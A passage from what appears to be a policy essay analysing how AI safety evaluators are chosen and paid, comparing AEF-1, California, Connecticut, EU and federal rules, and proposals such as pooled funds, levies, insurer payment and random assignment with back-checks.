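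Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard is weaker on personal ties and donors. In his invented example, Andy and his sister start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his sister his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors' stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed. If he is right, Andy could name the charity as his funder without disclosing that his father part-owns the company.

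Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it tests but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Under these rules, Scale AI would have to disclose Meta's 49% stake when testing a Google model, but it could still do the test. His last objection, that AEF-1 can't prevent the promise of future access from shaping a report, applies to any standard that binds evaluators but not developers.

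The Forum's members also wrote the rules they now follow. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. Longview runs pooled funds that support METR. People with such careers know where conflicts of interest arise, but they also benefit from rules that their own organisations can meet.

### The researchers' letter

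The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter that AI researchers signed on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, is stricter than AEF-1 about commercial ties. It states that leading AI developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant commercial business with them. The organisations should accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and be open about the broader terms of the evaluation. More than 200 people had signed by early October, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

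The ban on other business covers dealings with any leading developer, so it would exclude a company that evaluated Anthropic while selling data to Google. The phrase "other reward" is broad enough to include future contracts and free computing power. But the letter doesn't say how much business counts as significant, or how anyone would prove that a developer had offered more work in exchange for a mild report.

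The letter applies its conditions to the "evaluation organization", which is ambiguous when two organizations are involved. Suppose Accenture picked and paid a small nonprofit with no commercial ties to do the testing, and could edit its report. A developer could still claim to meet the letter's conditions because the nonprofit met them. The signatories could close this gap by applying the conditions to everyone who can choose the evaluator or change its findings. Donors would need a separate rule, because a foundation can hold shares in a developer without doing business with it.

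Anthropic had proposed a narrower test in June 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the company's proposal for a law on advanced AI. An evaluator would need to have no financial interest in the developer and be free of major conflicts "with respect to the individuals involved in conducting the review". Staff at Faculty with no personal stake in Anthropic might pass this test even though their parent company sells services built on Claude, depending on whether those sales count as a financial interest. Under the proposal, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise face few limits on what they could publish. By October, however, Anthropic was reserving a right to approve reports by new firms.

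### The White House accord and the European code

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord 11 days after the letter. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. The accord is voluntary and, as CNBC noted, left funding unresolved. A developer could therefore hire a consulting group that sells the developer's products and still say it had kept the pledge.

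The European Union's code of practice has more legal weight because the European AI Office oversees the rules it supports. Companies choose whether to sign, which explains why Koivula and Tlaie can write that the code sets out when independent assessments are required, while NPR calls outside evaluation in Europe a recommendation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say the code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what this means in practice. They propose a common way to describe types and levels of access, so that developers and evaluators mean the same thing when they discuss it.

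The AI Office held a workshop on what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A definition of independence would need to cover indirect payments to the evaluator, or a developer could comply by paying through an intermediary.

### California's two laws

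California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. The first, SB 813, became law on September 9 as chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative record reproduced in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, but its description of the bill fits an early version. In that version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certified developer sued for harm would have started with a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption as they rewrote the bill.

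The enacted law requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028. Such an organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that tie any payment to the results, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The market-rate rule makes it harder to hide a reward in a generous fee. Read literally, though, it covers only payment from the assessed company, so a consulting group could overpay an evaluator on a developer's behalf. The ban on tying payment to results applies to "any payment", whoever makes it, so it also covers payments made through intermediaries.

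Another criterion in the law is whether the organisation depends on the assessed company, or its affiliates, for its operations or management. The law doesn't list financial dependence, but it does require the agency to consider whether the organisation ensures that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgement. An evaluator that earned 90% of its income from one developer could argue that its judgement was unaffected, and the agency would find that hard to disprove. The agency could avoid this argument by including a numerical limit on that share in its criteria.

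SB 813 comes closer than most rules to requiring disclosure of the payment chain. Each approved organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence. But a donor who has supported an evaluator from the start may never appear as a change, so the agency would have to ask about existing funders when the organisation applies. "Sources of funding" could also mean either the original donor or the intermediary that pays the evaluator, so an evaluator paid from a pooled fund might name only the fund.

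No company has to hire one of these organisations. A developer that is sued can cite an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The law defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Many pre-release tests of a model's capabilities would probably fall outside that definition.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They must also decline an audit if they have any financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Under this law, Andy could not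 negotiate with his sister, and his father's stake might also disqualify him.

The summary of an earlier version also included bans on joining an audited company within 12 months of the audit and on auditing an employer from the past year, but legislators deleted both from the summary as the bill changed. Without a waiting period, an auditor can start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. The general ban on relationships that impair independence might cover an auditor who was already counting on that job, but only if the agency found out.

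The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. Anyone can report misconduct through the register, including testers at the far end of a payment chain. However, the summary mentions protection from retaliation only for an auditor's employees, and a freelancer on a labour platform may not count as an employee.

Licensed accountants and their firms can be exempt from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules. If the agency thinks one of them has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which must investigate. A large accounting firm that moved into AI evaluation could therefore answer mainly to its own profession's board.

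### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Unlike the California laws, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to commission audits. The developers will presumably also choose and pay the auditors.

Connecticut is starting with a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations over several years. LawAI explains that certificates from these organisations would help companies in court but not fully protect them. A certificate with legal value gives developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. If each of the five had an independent 20% chance of passing a developer that should fail, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would pass it. The department could reduce this risk by making developers disclose every organisation they approached.

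Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. These organisations would report to federal overseers, so developers could no longer keep a bad result from the government. But LawAI, which prefers compulsory insurance, points out that under this bill and similar state schemes, developers would typically still select and pay their certifiers.

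The table compares the rules, with a dash where the sources don't address the point.

| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | What it bars | Must evaluators disclose the whole payment chain? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Usually the developer | The developer may | Results-based funding and developer control, as SecureBio applies it | No, according to Bak-Coleman's reading on donors | Nobody; evaluators adopt it voluntarily |
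| Researchers' letter | The developer | Not fixed | Ownership or governance by developers, other significant business with them, results-based rewards | Partly: conflicts of interest and the broader terms | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | The developer | – | Evaluators must be independent | – | The European AI Office |
| White House accord | The developer | Not settled | Evaluators must be independent | – | Nobody |
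| California SB 813 | Usually the developer | The developer may, at market rates | Results-based payment; operational or management dependence | Partly: relevant changes in funding sources | The Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | – | – | Job talks during the audit; any interest likely to impair independence | – | The same agency, the attorney general and the accountancy board |
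| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | – | – | – |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | – | – | The consumer-protection department approves organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | – | – | Federal overseers |

Nearly all of these rules let the developer choose the evaluator. The payment restrictions mostly ban fees that depend on the result, so they don't address the evaluator's incentive to please the developer in the hope of being rehired.

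### Would the accountants' fee limit work?

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants limits how much a financial audit firm can depend on one client for fees. If a client such as a listed company or bank supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the people who oversee the client. It must also consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. After five such years, it must normally resign as the client's auditor.

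The code counts a listed client together with its related companies, so a client can't avoid the limit by paying through a subsidiary. This doesn't extend to an unrelated consulting group. Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million. Developer A pays it $1 million directly and $3 million through a consulting group. Developer B pays it $2 million through the same group, and the remaining $4 million comes from 20 small clients.

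| Way of counting | Developer A | Developer B | Consulting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money each pays the evaluator directly | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Money that each originally supplied | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Money that each could withhold | 40% | 20% | 50% |

If the evaluator counts only direct payments, Developer A is under the limit. The consulting group is far over it, but the limit applies only to income from the company being evaluated, and nobody is evaluating the group. Counting by original source catches both developers but misses the group, while the method in the last row catches all three. The percentages in that row add up to more than 100 because Developer A and the group could each cut off the same $3 million.

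A limit on the money that any one party could withhold from an evaluator would therefore work for indirect payment, at least if the evaluator knew where its money came from. The limit would also have to include donations and free computing credits, because a limit on fees wouldn't affect an evaluator that charges none.

Even a well-designed limit could do harm in a field with so few customers. An evaluator paid only by developers would need at least seven paying similar amounts to keep each below 15% of its income, and there are barely that many leading developers. But Accenture could receive more than $10 billion a year from Anthropic before reaching 15% of its revenue. A strict limit could therefore move work from small specialists to large groups that have other business with developers. The accountants' code partly addresses this problem by having firms consider whether one client matters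 too much to a single office or partner. For Accenture, the more useful figure would be Anthropic's share of Faculty's income.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report. Suppose one model in five has a certain danger. An evaluator with no conflict of interest finds and reports it 80% of the time, while one with a conflict reports it only 50% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean report from the first evaluator, the chance that the danger is present falls from 20% to about 5%. After a clean report from the second, it falls only to about 11%, but a reader who doesn't know about the conflict will assume it has fallen to 5%.

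A reader who learns of an evaluator's conflict of interest no longer mistakes its report for an unbiased one, but the report is still less informative than an unbiased one would have been. The reader also needs to know roughly how large the bias is, which no disclosure form can show. People may ignore the disclosure, or distrust an honest evaluator because it lists many ties. An evaluator might even feel freer to be lenient once it has warned its readers.

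Disclosure rules can affect who does an evaluation, even before anyone reads a disclosure. A consulting group that must report its sales of a developer's products alongside its findings might pass the work to a firm with no such sales. If evaluators all used the same form, researchers could also compare findings by payer over several years. UK AISI expects the practices governments have agreed through NAAIMES to make evaluations easier to compare, and agreed disclosures could make payment arrangements easier to compare too.

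An evaluator can disclose only what it knows. It can name the fund that pays it, but perhaps not the people who pay the fund. So each party would have to tell the next where the money came from, as a condition of payment. An evaluator would also have to refuse any contract that stops it from naming a funder. Epoch AI had agreed to such a contract for FrontierMath. If a rule had required it to disclose its funders without also barring such contracts, it would have had to break either the rule or the contract.

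Donors may want privacy, and companies may not want rivals to learn their prices. A disclosure form could meet both concerns by giving amounts in ranges and naming only anyone who could withhold 5% or more of the evaluator's income. This would hide small gifts, which are unlikely to matter, but reveal a donor who provided half the budget.

### An illustrative disclosure

In this invented example, a developer, Alder, pays a consulting group, Brook, which pays an evaluator, Cedar. Cedar pays freelance testers and writes the disclosure.

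> Alder paid Brook $2 million for this evaluation. Brook paid us $900,000 of that, and we paid 12 freelance testers $180,000 by the hour. No payment depended on the findings. Alder chose Brook, and Brook chose us from three bidders. Last year 40% of our income came originally from Alder, all of it through Brook. Brook's other clients supplied a further 10%. No donor gave us more than 5%. Brook earned $60 million last year from services built on Alder's models. We have no other business with Alder. One of the four people who wrote our conclusions worked at Alder until March 2025 and owns no shares in it. We know of no other close ties between our staff or testers and Alder. Alder set the scope and gave us nine working days, although we had asked for 20. It also supplied computing credits with a list price of $150,000. Alder and Brook both read our draft. Alder asked for nine changes and we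 made four. One of those four removed details of a safeguard, which makes our second conclusion harder to check. Brook asked for no changes. Brook is negotiating another evaluation with Alder and may hire us for it. Brook did not tell us whether its managers' bonuses depend on sales to Alder.

In the last row of the fee table, the two figures for dependence are the 40% of Cedar's income that Alder could withhold and the 50% that Brook could withhold. A disclosure that named only Cedar's direct payer would have left out Alder, the company with the most to lose from a severe report.

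Cedar could write most of this from its own records. Cedar would need Brook's help with the original fee and the $60 million in sales, so Brook's contract would have to require it to share those figures. The admission about bonuses does Cedar little harm, and readers can learn from it what to ask Brook. Cedar would probably be most tempted to leave out the sentence about future work, since nobody has promised it anything yet.

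## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even if Cedar disclosed that Alder and Brook could each cut off a large share of its income, both companies would keep that power. Reformers have proposed removing it by having developers pay into a common fund, charging them a compulsory levy, or making insurers pay for evaluations. They have also proposed choosing evaluators by lot, which could be combined with any of these funding sources.

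### A pooled industry fund

Developers already have a small common fund. The founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and a few donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Two of the donors, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, also support METR.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, first administered the fund through an entity called Meridian Prime. Its launch notice, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, though Meridian also planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own industry body, has managed the fund since then. A new fund could guard against such a transfer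 by letting someone other than its contributors choose the next administrator.

The AI Safety Fund gives research grants and doesn't pick an evaluator for each new model. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed the AI Assessment Fund, which would. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set the qualifications for evaluators, and select and pay them. Evaluators would get secure access to the models and a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After a set period, a different evaluator would take over. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify who would publish the findings or whether the developer could edit them first, so the fund would need rules for both.

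They estimated that each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. That is roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Spending has since grown, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year. At the same rate, the four would owe about $360 million in total, an average of $90 million each, if all of that spending counted. If only half of it was for general-purpose AI, the fund would get about $180 million, still 13 times what METR received in contributions in 2024.

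OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a charge on capital spending would fall mainly on the companies that own the data centres. The fund could instead base the charge on what each developer spends on computing for its own models, whether it buys or rents the machines.

A pool protects an evaluator from one developer's grudge, but the contributors may all want mild reports, and they could get them without interfering in any particular evaluation. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund would approve evaluation methods with input from industry, academia and nonprofits. Developers could use their input to keep out a test that all their models would fail. The fund needs some advice from developers, who know their systems best, but it could let evaluators spend part of each budget on methods they choose themselves.

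Control of the board depends on its voting rules as well as its seats. If developers hold four of nine seats, the other five directors can approve an evaluator without them by simple majority, but if approval takes six votes, the developers can block anyone they all dislike. Removing developers from the board would end that veto, but they could still stop contributing to a voluntary fund. With four equal contributors, each could cut the budget by a quarter by leaving. Having contributions paid several years in advance would make that threat much weaker.

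### A public levy

A law could make the contributions compulsory by setting a levy and defining which developers owe it. An agency would collect the levy, and a public body would use it to pay the evaluator it assigned to each developer. The public body would publish each evaluator's report, leaving out only legally protected information. No developer could leave the scheme, and new companies would have to join once they reached the legal threshold.

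Anthropic (2026) supports parts of this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June. It recommends that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so they can stay financially independent of any given developer. It also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

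While developers can still restrict publication, rating evaluators on their public reasoning could penalize some for omissions they didn't choose. An evaluator that had to cut half its evidence at a developer's request might look less rigorous than one whose contract let it publish more. The agency could avoid this by rating the full report in private.

In October 2026, Anthropic pitched a draft bill to members of Congress that would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. This is consistent with the framework, which presents pooled funding as one possible safeguard. But if the bill became law in that form, developers would have little reason to set up a pool, since paying directly would be legal and would give them more control.

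The size of the levy shouldn't depend on what the evaluator finds. If a severe finding raised a developer's charge from $10 million to $30 million, the developer would have $20 million more to gain from a mild one. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee for each large training run, with the government acting as insurer. The fee would rise with effective compute, which measures the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient methods, and wouldn't change with an evaluator's opinion of the finished model.

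Opponents of a levy can point to the risk that officials would assign evaluators for political reasons. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. A government in such a dispute might assign a hostile evaluator to Anthropic, or a friendly one to a company it preferred. Fixing the levy in law for several years and drawing the evaluators by lot in public would leave officials much less room to do this. They could still influence which evaluators qualify, so a court or another independent body would need to hear appeals from those left out.

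A levy also doesn't give the evaluator access. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by listing it as a violation for a developer to give an evaluator too little time or access. An agency could then seek a remedy, such as a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate with an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

The agency that runs the levy could become too powerful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a single clearinghouse to provide accreditation, funding and independence. One body would be simpler for a small field to deal with. But if that body could withdraw both accreditation and funding, evaluators would risk losing both by criticising it.

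In the meantime, developers are making their own arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for leading developers to hire external safety auditors. By the time Congress could pass a levy, developers and their auditors might be used to working together and share an interest in keeping things as they are.

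### Insurers as payers

Demand for evaluations could also come from people who would lose money if a model caused harm. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors or large business customers might push developers to hire auditors. Developers would still be the ones hiring them, however.

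Some of AVERI's donors have a stake in these ideas, including Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance. AVERI has also accepted gifts from current employees of leading developers, although METR refuses such gifts. Brundage said the donors from inside the industry "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, but they might also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

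Gabriel Weil, a law professor, goes further in an essay that the newsletter AI Frontiers published and LawAI republished. He would put the insurer in charge of the evaluation. The law would require each leading developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before agreeing to cover a developer, an insurer would have its own specialists or an outside evaluator assess the developer's models. The insurer would base the premium on that assessment and monitor the developer during the policy. It could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a safety problem. If the model caused harm, the insurer would pay. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

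Insurers have supported safety testing before. In 1894, fire insurers backed a new electrical testing bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests. Weil thinks that arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they insist on safety. An AI system, however, might attack a company that never bought it. Car insurance is a closer parallel because it covers harm to strangers. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

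An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment of a developer's risk, but the developer would still choose the insurer. Weil expects competition to keep premiums accurate, because an insurer will lose money on claims if it charges too little and lose the client if it charges too much. This works when claims are frequent enough for underpricing to lead to losses quickly. Otherwise an insurer could win a developer's business by assessing it leniently and collect premiums for years before anything went wrong.

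The developer may also tell an insurer's evaluator less. If it admits to a weakness, its premium may rise, or the insurer may later cite the admission to refuse a claim. Weil responds that insurers charge more when they can't judge a risk, so a secretive developer would pay higher premiums. That should make developers open about problems they expect an evaluator to notice, but it gives them less reason to volunteer problems that nobody else would find.

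### Harms too rare or too large to insure

Insurers are less useful for the dangers that worry many safety evaluators most. Suppose a policy pays at most $5 billion for any one event, and a developer's models pose the two risks in the table.

| Invented risk | Chance per year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hacking incident | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
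| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 98% of the expected damage but only 20% of what the insurer expects to pay. An evaluation that cost $10 million and led to changes that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. The insurer would save only $2.5 million, so it wouldn't buy the evaluation. With a limit of $50 billion, it would save $25 million and the evaluation would be worth buying, provided the insurer could pay out that much.

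Weil argues that the government wouldn't need expertise in AI to oversee insurers, since it would mainly set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. The example suggests that setting the minimum is harder than it sounds. The amount of cover affects which evaluations insurers will pay for, and choosing it well requires some idea of how much harm the models could do.

Weil accepts that insurance alone can't deal with the worst risks, and wants public oversight of them. He also argues that many precautions reduce the risk of both catastrophes and smaller harms. Better containment during tests, for instance, might prevent an ordinary hacking incident as well as the loss of control of a far more capable system. This argument is convincing for containment and for security against theft, but less so for evaluations of whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic, because those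 evaluations may help prevent few smaller insurance claims.

Correlated losses cause a different problem. Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%. If all five systems share a flaw and always fail together, the chance of five losses at once is 2%. The insurer would pay an average of $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second it must be ready to pay $5 billion in a single year. It might charge much more or refuse to cover AI at all.

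Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The paper judges that generative AI fails three of nine tests of insurability and strains five more. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Cyber insurers also lacked data, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), because companies didn't disclose attacks they weren't required to report.

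Weil has taken different positions on how much data insurers need. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which he co-wrote for AI Frontiers in January 2026, states that pricing insurance requires a stable record of past damage, which AI lacks. In July he wrote that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and noted that they covered satellite launches before any satellite had been lost. The two positions can be reconciled, because the first essay was about extreme catastrophes and the second was mostly about smaller harms. An insurer could perhaps guess at the cost of a chatbot's errors and correct its price after a bad year, but a bad guess about a catastrophe might bankrupt it.

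One way to cover larger losses is a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers explains that investors would put up money for a separate legal entity to hold as collateral, and the developer would pay them regular interest. The investors could lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred, so they would want an accurate estimate of the risk. But if the developer chose and paid the evaluator that produced the estimate, the developer would be in the same position as a company that pays for its own credit rating. The investors could instead appoint the evaluator and pay it from the interest they receive.

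Weil also suggests making every leading developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators are for a reactor accident. This could improve a pooled fund, because each developer would have a financial reason to want strict reports on the others. They might still agree to accept lenient reports on one another, but each would be taking on some of its rivals' risk by doing so.

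*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. One complication it discusses is that some companies are too poor to pay for the damage they cause. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in regulation by insurance succeeding. Because insurers pay less than a catastrophe would cost, it may be most sensible for them to fund evaluations of common harms and for a levy to fund evaluations of rare ones.

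### Drawing evaluators by lot and checking their work

Under random assignment, neither developers nor funders choose the evaluator. A public body or fund keeps a list of qualified organisations for each kind of evaluation. For each new model, it excludes organisations with a serious conflict of interest and picks one of the rest at random. The evaluator receives a fee fixed in advance, and another organisation repeats a sample of its tests. The body or fund then publishes both sets of results.

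A similar combination, with pooled pay, greatly reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. It is less clear whether AI has enough evaluators for such a system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) states that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum's members are developers who currently choose their own evaluators, so they benefit from this argument, but it may still be correct. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) counters that the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and audit firms.

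A rough calculation suggests that the number of people isn't the main obstacle. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and each model needs an evaluation in the four areas that Anthropic's framework covers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. That makes 96 evaluations. If each takes five people 20 working days, the year's work would need about 44 full-time people, and repeating a fifth of it would take about nine more. METR alone has almost that many staff. But if a quarter of the evaluations fell in the same month, that month's work would need 120 people, and embedded evaluators would be occupied for much longer than 20 days.

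The number of organisations is a bigger problem, because evaluators aren't interchangeable. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes providers that range from technical testers to experts such as doctors who judge how a system performs in their field. Suppose only three organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons. One has a senior employee married to someone at the developer, and another did the last evaluation and must rotate off. That leaves one organisation, so there can be no draw. With six organisations and the same two exclusions, the draw would be among four.

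Developers could fairly object that frequent changes of evaluator would spread their secrets across the field. This problem would be smaller if evaluators worked only on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment, and assignments of a year or two would mean fewer changes. In areas with only two or three qualified organisations, it might be better to keep the same evaluator for longer and spend the money on back-checks.

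In a small field, it matters a great deal who does the back-checks, because evaluators who take turns checking each other have a reason to be generous. The colleges in Gujarat didn't have this problem because they weren't competing with the auditors. A government institute or a university could back-check AI evaluations, ideally without knowing whose work it was checking.

Choosing which results to repeat can also introduce bias. The Forum reports that repeat testing usually focuses on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a good use of limited time, but an evaluator may notice that only alarming results get checked. Part of the sample should therefore be random, with extra attention to results just under a threshold, where many of the Gujarat auditors' false readings fell.

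Honest evaluators won't always get the same result, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a model's true success rate on a task is 30% and two evaluators each run it 50 times, their results could easily differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance. A bonus for matching the back-check, as in Gujarat, would partly reward luck. More runs would help, as would delaying the bonus until an evaluator had completed many tests.

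Back-checkers must also be able to spot a softened finding. In the invented case from the model of softening, the evaluator reports candidly only if the chance of exposure is above about 17%, and it starts at 10%. Suppose back-checkers repeat a random fifth of the tests. If they notice 70% of the softened findings in those tests, the chance of exposure rises to about 23%, and the evaluator reports candidly. If they notice only 30%, it rises to about 15%, and the evaluator still softens its findings. They would then have to repeat about a quarter of the tests to reach the threshold. Training back-checkers to recognise lenient wording could therefore be as useful as checking more results.

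### Effects on split loyalty

The table compares the four designs on the conditions that make split loyalty likely. It assumes each design runs as its supporters intend, and that the fund, levy and insurance schemes do not use random assignment or back-checks.

| Condition | Pooled industry fund | Public levy and assignment | Insurer pays | Random assignment with back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
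| The parties want different reports | Leaves it: developers may all prefer mild reports | Leaves it, and can add political interests | Reduces it for common harms; leaves it for catastrophes | Leaves it |
| A softened report is hard to detect | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reduces it where claims are frequent | Removes much of it, if back-checkers can spot leniency |
| Those who reward the evaluator don't rely on its report | Mostly leaves it | Reduces it if the public body uses the report | Removes it for the insurer; leaves it for the public | Leaves it, but makes future work harder to use as a reward |
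| The evaluator depends on a few clients | Removes dependence on one developer; creates dependence on the fund | Removes dependence on developers; creates dependence on the agency | Creates dependence on a few insurers | Removes the link between a report and the next assignment |
| Duties conflict and no rule ranks them | Leaves it unless the fund's contracts rank them | Removes it if the law ranks them | Can create a conflict between the insurer's confidentiality and the public's safety | Leaves it |
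| Readers can't see the payment chain | Adds a layer, which the fund can disclose | Removes it if the law makes payments and assignments public | Adds a layer, which may stay private unless the law requires disclosure | Leaves it |
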